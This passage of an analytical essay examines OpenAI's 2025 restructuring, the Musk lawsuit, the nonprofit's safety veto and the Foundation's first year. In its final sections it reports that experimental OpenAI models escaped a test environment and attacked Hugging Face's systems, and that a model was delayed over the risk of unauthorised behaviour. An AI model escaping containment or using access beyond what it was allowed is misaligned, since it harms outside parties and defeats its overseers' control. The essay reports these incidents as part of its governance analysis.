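The first argument leaves out control, which the April signatories considered the nonprofit's most important asset. The Mozilla comparison is loose, since the Mozilla Foundation owns its subsidiary outright, while OpenAI's subsidiary has outside investors with large claims on its profits.

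Much of the letter is about Musk, whose name appears nearly twenty times. The lawyers accused him of a "campaign of harassment and misinformation" and called his $97.4 billion bid a sham. They wrote that many of OpenAI's most powerful detractors "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters", and that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". The charge of self-interest is fair against Musk, who owns a competitor. The lawyers gave no evidence that it applied to the coalition, and one of the coalition's leaders, Orson Aguilar, complained that OpenAI was implying the group worked with Musk. The organisers of Not for Private Gain, a separate group, told Lovely that they had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors and that none of their signatories worked for one.

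The lawyers also said there was "zero support" for the coalition's claim that employees had backed Altman in November 2023 to protect their own money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman told Lovely that the lawyers' statement was a lie. Employees were about to sell shares at the time, and "people had millions of dollars on the line". One anonymous account cannot establish what hundreds of people were thinking, but the pending sale gives the coalition's claim some support.

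OpenAI conceded more about investors than it had to. It said that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of its structure, and that the money it did raise was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". Lovely saw a contradiction with an earlier press report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but both can be true if some investors refused while others wanted more than they could get. The concession makes it harder to accept the lawyers' description of the plan as simply the product of "careful consideration" by the board, since the board faced a deadline with billions of dollars at stake.

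### The broken promise in court

OpenAI was accused of breaking its founding promise, and it answered mainly in *Musk v. Altman*, the federal case Musk brought in August 2024. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring but let the case continue. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's donations of about $45 million had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use property for a charitable purpose. In January 2026 she sent that question to trial because she found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By April only four of Musk's original 26 claims remained against OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) listed them as unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust.

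OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), it also argued that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers also described his donations as unconditional. It helped their case that Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself in early 2018, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, which the other founders refused.

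This defence answers Musk well but Marcus much less well, because Marcus argued that OpenAI had also made promises to California and the world. OpenAI made those commitments in its certificate of incorporation and tax filings, and Musk could not have released it from them, whatever he knew. Knowing about a for-profit subsidiary in 2018 is also not the same as accepting a plan, six years later, to end the nonprofit's control of it.

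The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as too late, along with a related claim against Microsoft. The jurors answered only questions about timing, and neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had made or broken a binding promise.

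Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026.

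The finding gives some support to OpenAI's claim that Musk knew early on about the conduct he later complained of, but none to its claim that there was no promise. It does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case.

### What OpenAI's lead is worth

OpenAI was more afraid of keeping every legal constraint and falling behind its competitors for lack of money. Its board would still have owed its duty to humanity, but would have had little influence over how AGI arrived. Critics were more afraid that OpenAI would stay in front under directors who had to weigh shareholders' losses against safety. The company would then have had that influence, but there would have been less assurance about how it would use it.

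To justify looser constraints, OpenAI would have to show that its lead benefits humanity more than the constraints do. That depends on who would lead otherwise, and OpenAI was inconsistent about this. The April signatories had asked whether it thought humanity would be in danger if another leading company built AGI first. On 5 May 2025 Altman wrote of "many great AGI companies" and named Anthropic and xAI as precedents for becoming a PBC. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers warned California about for-profit rivals with no charitable commitment, and their first example was xAI, which they described as a PBC without a charitable mission. OpenAI's lead matters less if its rivals are as good as Altman suggested, and becoming a PBC is not much of a safeguard if they are as worrying as the lawyers suggested.

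## The May 2025 revision and whether it was a real concession

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. This was the only major change to the December plan. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit. Investors and staff would hold ordinary shares, the profit caps would end, and the nonprofit would become a large shareholder.

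OpenAI said it had revised the plan after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Altman told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision, but Oreskovic (2025) plainly doubted this in *OpenAI’s big reversal on its planned restructuring may replace one problem*. The attorneys general probably mattered most, since either of them could have gone to court to stop the plan.

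Taylor, the board's chair, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, but the plan changed more than that suggests. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and the mission came before profit in all its decisions. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would choose the directors who managed it, and those directors would have to weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. Taylor also said the two boards would probably have the same members at first, according to O'Brien and Beaty's (2025) *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. He would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be.

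Altman said investors were "happy to continue to fund us" on these terms, which suggests that the concession cost them little.

### Early reactions

The day after the announcement, Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, saw "something to celebrate" and a chance to make the arrangement work. But she wanted details of how the nonprofit would actually exercise control, and asked what would "back that up".

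Marcus was more suspicious. On X he recommended someone else's "important thread" about "what was NOT said, and what it might mean", though he explained little of his own reasoning in the post. Page Hedley, who led the April letter, asked whether OpenAI's commercial goals would still legally come second to its mission, and who would own the technology. OpenAI had addressed neither question.

In *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring*, Lovely called the news an "apparent victory" for OpenAI's opponents but said it might be "more complicated". He doubted that the nonprofit's board would stand up to Altman again after failing to remove him in 2023, whatever its legal powers. He also predicted that the nonprofit would get tens of billions of dollars for giving up the profit caps, and would spend much of it on OpenAI's own services for charities and governments. The nonprofit did get that much,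 at least in shares, but there is little sign so far that it is spending it this way.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave his verdict in a headline, *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*. Oreskovic thought OpenAI had hidden the conflict between mission and profit, which would get worse until the next crisis. He also asked whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's stake and so weaken its control.

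The organisers of the April letter wrote to the attorneys general again within two weeks. They argued that the nonprofit would not have total control over the new company, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025). One of them, Tyler Whitmer, objected that under the plan shareholders, who might have no real power, would replace the attorneys general as overseers. OpenAI's letter to California that month partly supported the critics, since under its proposal the nonprofit could still dismiss directors but would lose day-to-day control.

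### The August 2025 letter

On 4 August Marcus joined more than 100 people and organisations in signing an open letter to OpenAI. The other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had voted to dismiss Altman. According to Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, they complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table" and making a deal on humanity's behalf without showing anyone the contract.

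The signatories wanted answers to seven questions. Encode (2025), whose general counsel was one of the organisers, summarised the questions for the press. The signatories did not ask OpenAI to abandon the restructuring or pay a particular price, so people who disagreed about both could easily sign the letter. The San Francisco Foundation, for example, signed although its head had said he did not oppose a conversion.

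Most of the answers came on 28 October, when OpenAI completed the restructuring. Delaware and California had agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Four campaigners, including Hedley and Whitmer, reviewed the terms in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The table lists their findings next to the August questions.

| Subject of the August question | Position after October 2025 |
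|---|---|
| Legal duty to put the mission first | Applies to safety and security decisions only |
| The nonprofit's power | It appoints the PBC's directors and can block unsafe releases, but no longer manages the business |
| Directors' financial conflicts | Most PBC directors must be independent, in the PBC board's own judgement |
| Profit caps | None; the nonprofit has shares and a right to more |
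| Commercial use of AGI | OpenAI may sell AGI, and the nonprofit has no separate right to govern it |
| The Charter | The PBC must adopt it as its principles |
| The nonprofit's operating agreement with the subsidiary | The PBC has a public certificate of incorporation, but a 2024 document on the nonprofit's safety powers was still secret in November 2025 |

### The rule for safety decisions

The most important concession is that the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation. An ordinary PBC's board would have to weigh the shareholders' loss before it held back a dangerous model, but OpenAI's board must ignore that loss.

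The rule covers all of the Safety and Security Committee's decisions, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. Not For Private Gain regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Some decisions could fall inside or outside the rule. How much computing power to give safety researchers is both a safety question and a budget question, and a board that treated it as a budget question could consider profit.

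The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It oversees safety in model development and release, and can require changes or halt a release even when the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. This is a real veto, and the December plan had nothing like it. But Not For Private Gain doubted that part-time directors could use the veto effectively at a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts of their own.

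### The power over directors

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can dismiss them. The other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's 26% stake makes that difficult, because if the Foundation votes against a dismissal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two thirds.

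Another problem is that in October 2025 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board. They were choosing themselves as PBC directors, and would have to dismiss themselves. The agreements require annual training for directors with both roles, which may help someone who is confused about which duty applies, but won't help much if the directors' real loyalty is to the company. In that case, Not For Private Gain argued, the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless".

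Nonprofit control might even help management. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. If the directors of the Foundation mostly side with the company, their power to appoint its board protects them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. OpenAI may therefore have wanted some of what it conceded in May. The safety rule is better evidence of a real concession, because it limits what the directors themselves can do.

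### Oversight by the two states

The attorneys general also kept a role, which they would largely have lost under the December plan. They can act if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission when they appoint the PBC's board or decide whether to halt a model. The PBC's senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the Foundation's rights, and must pay for the experts they hire to assess it.

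California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose. Not For Private Gain was more careful. The attorneys general oversee charities, and the charity now controls less of the business, so their authority has narrowed. But they may use it more, because they now have regular meetings and specific terms to enforce.

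One of those terms, the adoption of the Charter, already looks uncertain. It restored OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, and a lawyer in Delaware's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not write the promise into the PBC's certificate, which would have made it legally binding. Six months later, OpenAI published the new statement of principles, which leaves out the promise.

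### Better than the plan, worse than before

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen rejected the restructuring on the day OpenAI completed it, calling it "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit. His objection is consistent with Public Citizen's earlier demand that the money go to a separate charity. The October terms instead gave the shares to OpenAI's own nonprofit, which had mostly the same directors as the company.

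Not For Private Gain concluded that the outcome was "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" and "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. These judgements are compatible because they use different baselines. The Foundation gained a veto over unsafe releases and the power to choose the board compared with the December plan. But it lost the management of the business, the duty to put the mission first in every decision, the right to govern AGI and its claim to profits above the caps, all of which it had under the structure in place from 2019.

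Whether the revision was a concession therefore depends on whether one thinks OpenAI was entitled to the December plan. Marcus thought OpenAI was breaking a promise, so he has good reason to compare the revision with the arrangement before that plan. On that view, OpenAI gave back part of what it had proposed to take. That part still matters, because a veto that a state official can enforce is worth more than another claim to benefit humanity. As *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out, the leading AI companies all make that claim.

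The financial terms are harder to judge. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Not For Private Gain compared the $130 billion with the roughly $30 billion the press had reported in January 2025. But in October 2024, before it conceded anything, OpenAI was reportedly already planning to give the nonprofit 25%, so the dollar figure grew mainly because OpenAI became more valuable.

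The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The warrant partly replaces the old claim on extraordinary profits, but it also lets the Foundation profit if OpenAI grows quickly, which is awkward because the Foundation's directors must decide when to slow OpenAI down.

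### The first year of the new structure

The clearest public case of restraint was OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to delay the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Because OpenAI attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns, the case is good evidence that the company will sometimes hold a model back, but much weaker evidence that the Committee can make it do so. The delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of heavy public pressure.

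The more worrying evidence came earlier, in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The Committee's responsibilities cover development as well as release, so the failure happened in an area it was supposed to oversee. California Attorney General Bonta's office later sued. According to its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If so, the Committee's veto would have been useless, because directors could not have halted an attack that management did not know about.

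Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against an ordinary company. The lawsuit shows that he is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it does little to test the nonprofit structure.

On 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

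Critics were unimpressed. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment from around the first anniversary of the agreements, noted that OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director from outside the PBC's board and did so about six weeks before the deadline. It suggested that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. That may be true, but *Not For Private Gain* had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano, the new director, plainly has it. A better objection is that only two of the 11 directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined in July, sit on both.

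The *Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its evidence on conflicts of interest is fairly strong. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares. Taylor runs Sierra, another company that does business with OpenAI. These facts do not prove that anyone acted improperly, but they show why it matters that the PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent.

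The *Report Card*'s evidence on safety is more mixed. It objects that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement. But since 2020, the legal purpose in OpenAI's articles had been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so the change probably altered no one's duty. The *Report Card* also lists the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, among four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

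### The Foundation's wealth and the coming share sale

The Foundation is now, on paper, the largest charity in the United States. According to a *New York Times* report on its first tax filing since the restructuring, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. It had begun that year with about $14 million on hand.

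Its spending has been much smaller. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It has since approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is a large increase, though $1 billion is only 4% of the $25 billion it promised in October 2025.

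Nearly all of this wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). The terms of the offering are not public. In September OpenAI ruled out an offering that year, and Altman cited safety risks (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026).

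The Foundation's power to choose the board comes from a special "Class N" share. As Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, it would therefore keep that power even if it sold its whole 26% stake. This largely answers Oreskovic's worry that new investors could dilute the nonprofit's control. But the Foundation will probably have to sell ordinary shares to pay for grants on the scale it has promised, and each sale would leave it with fewer votes to stop other shareholders from dismissing a director who put the mission first.
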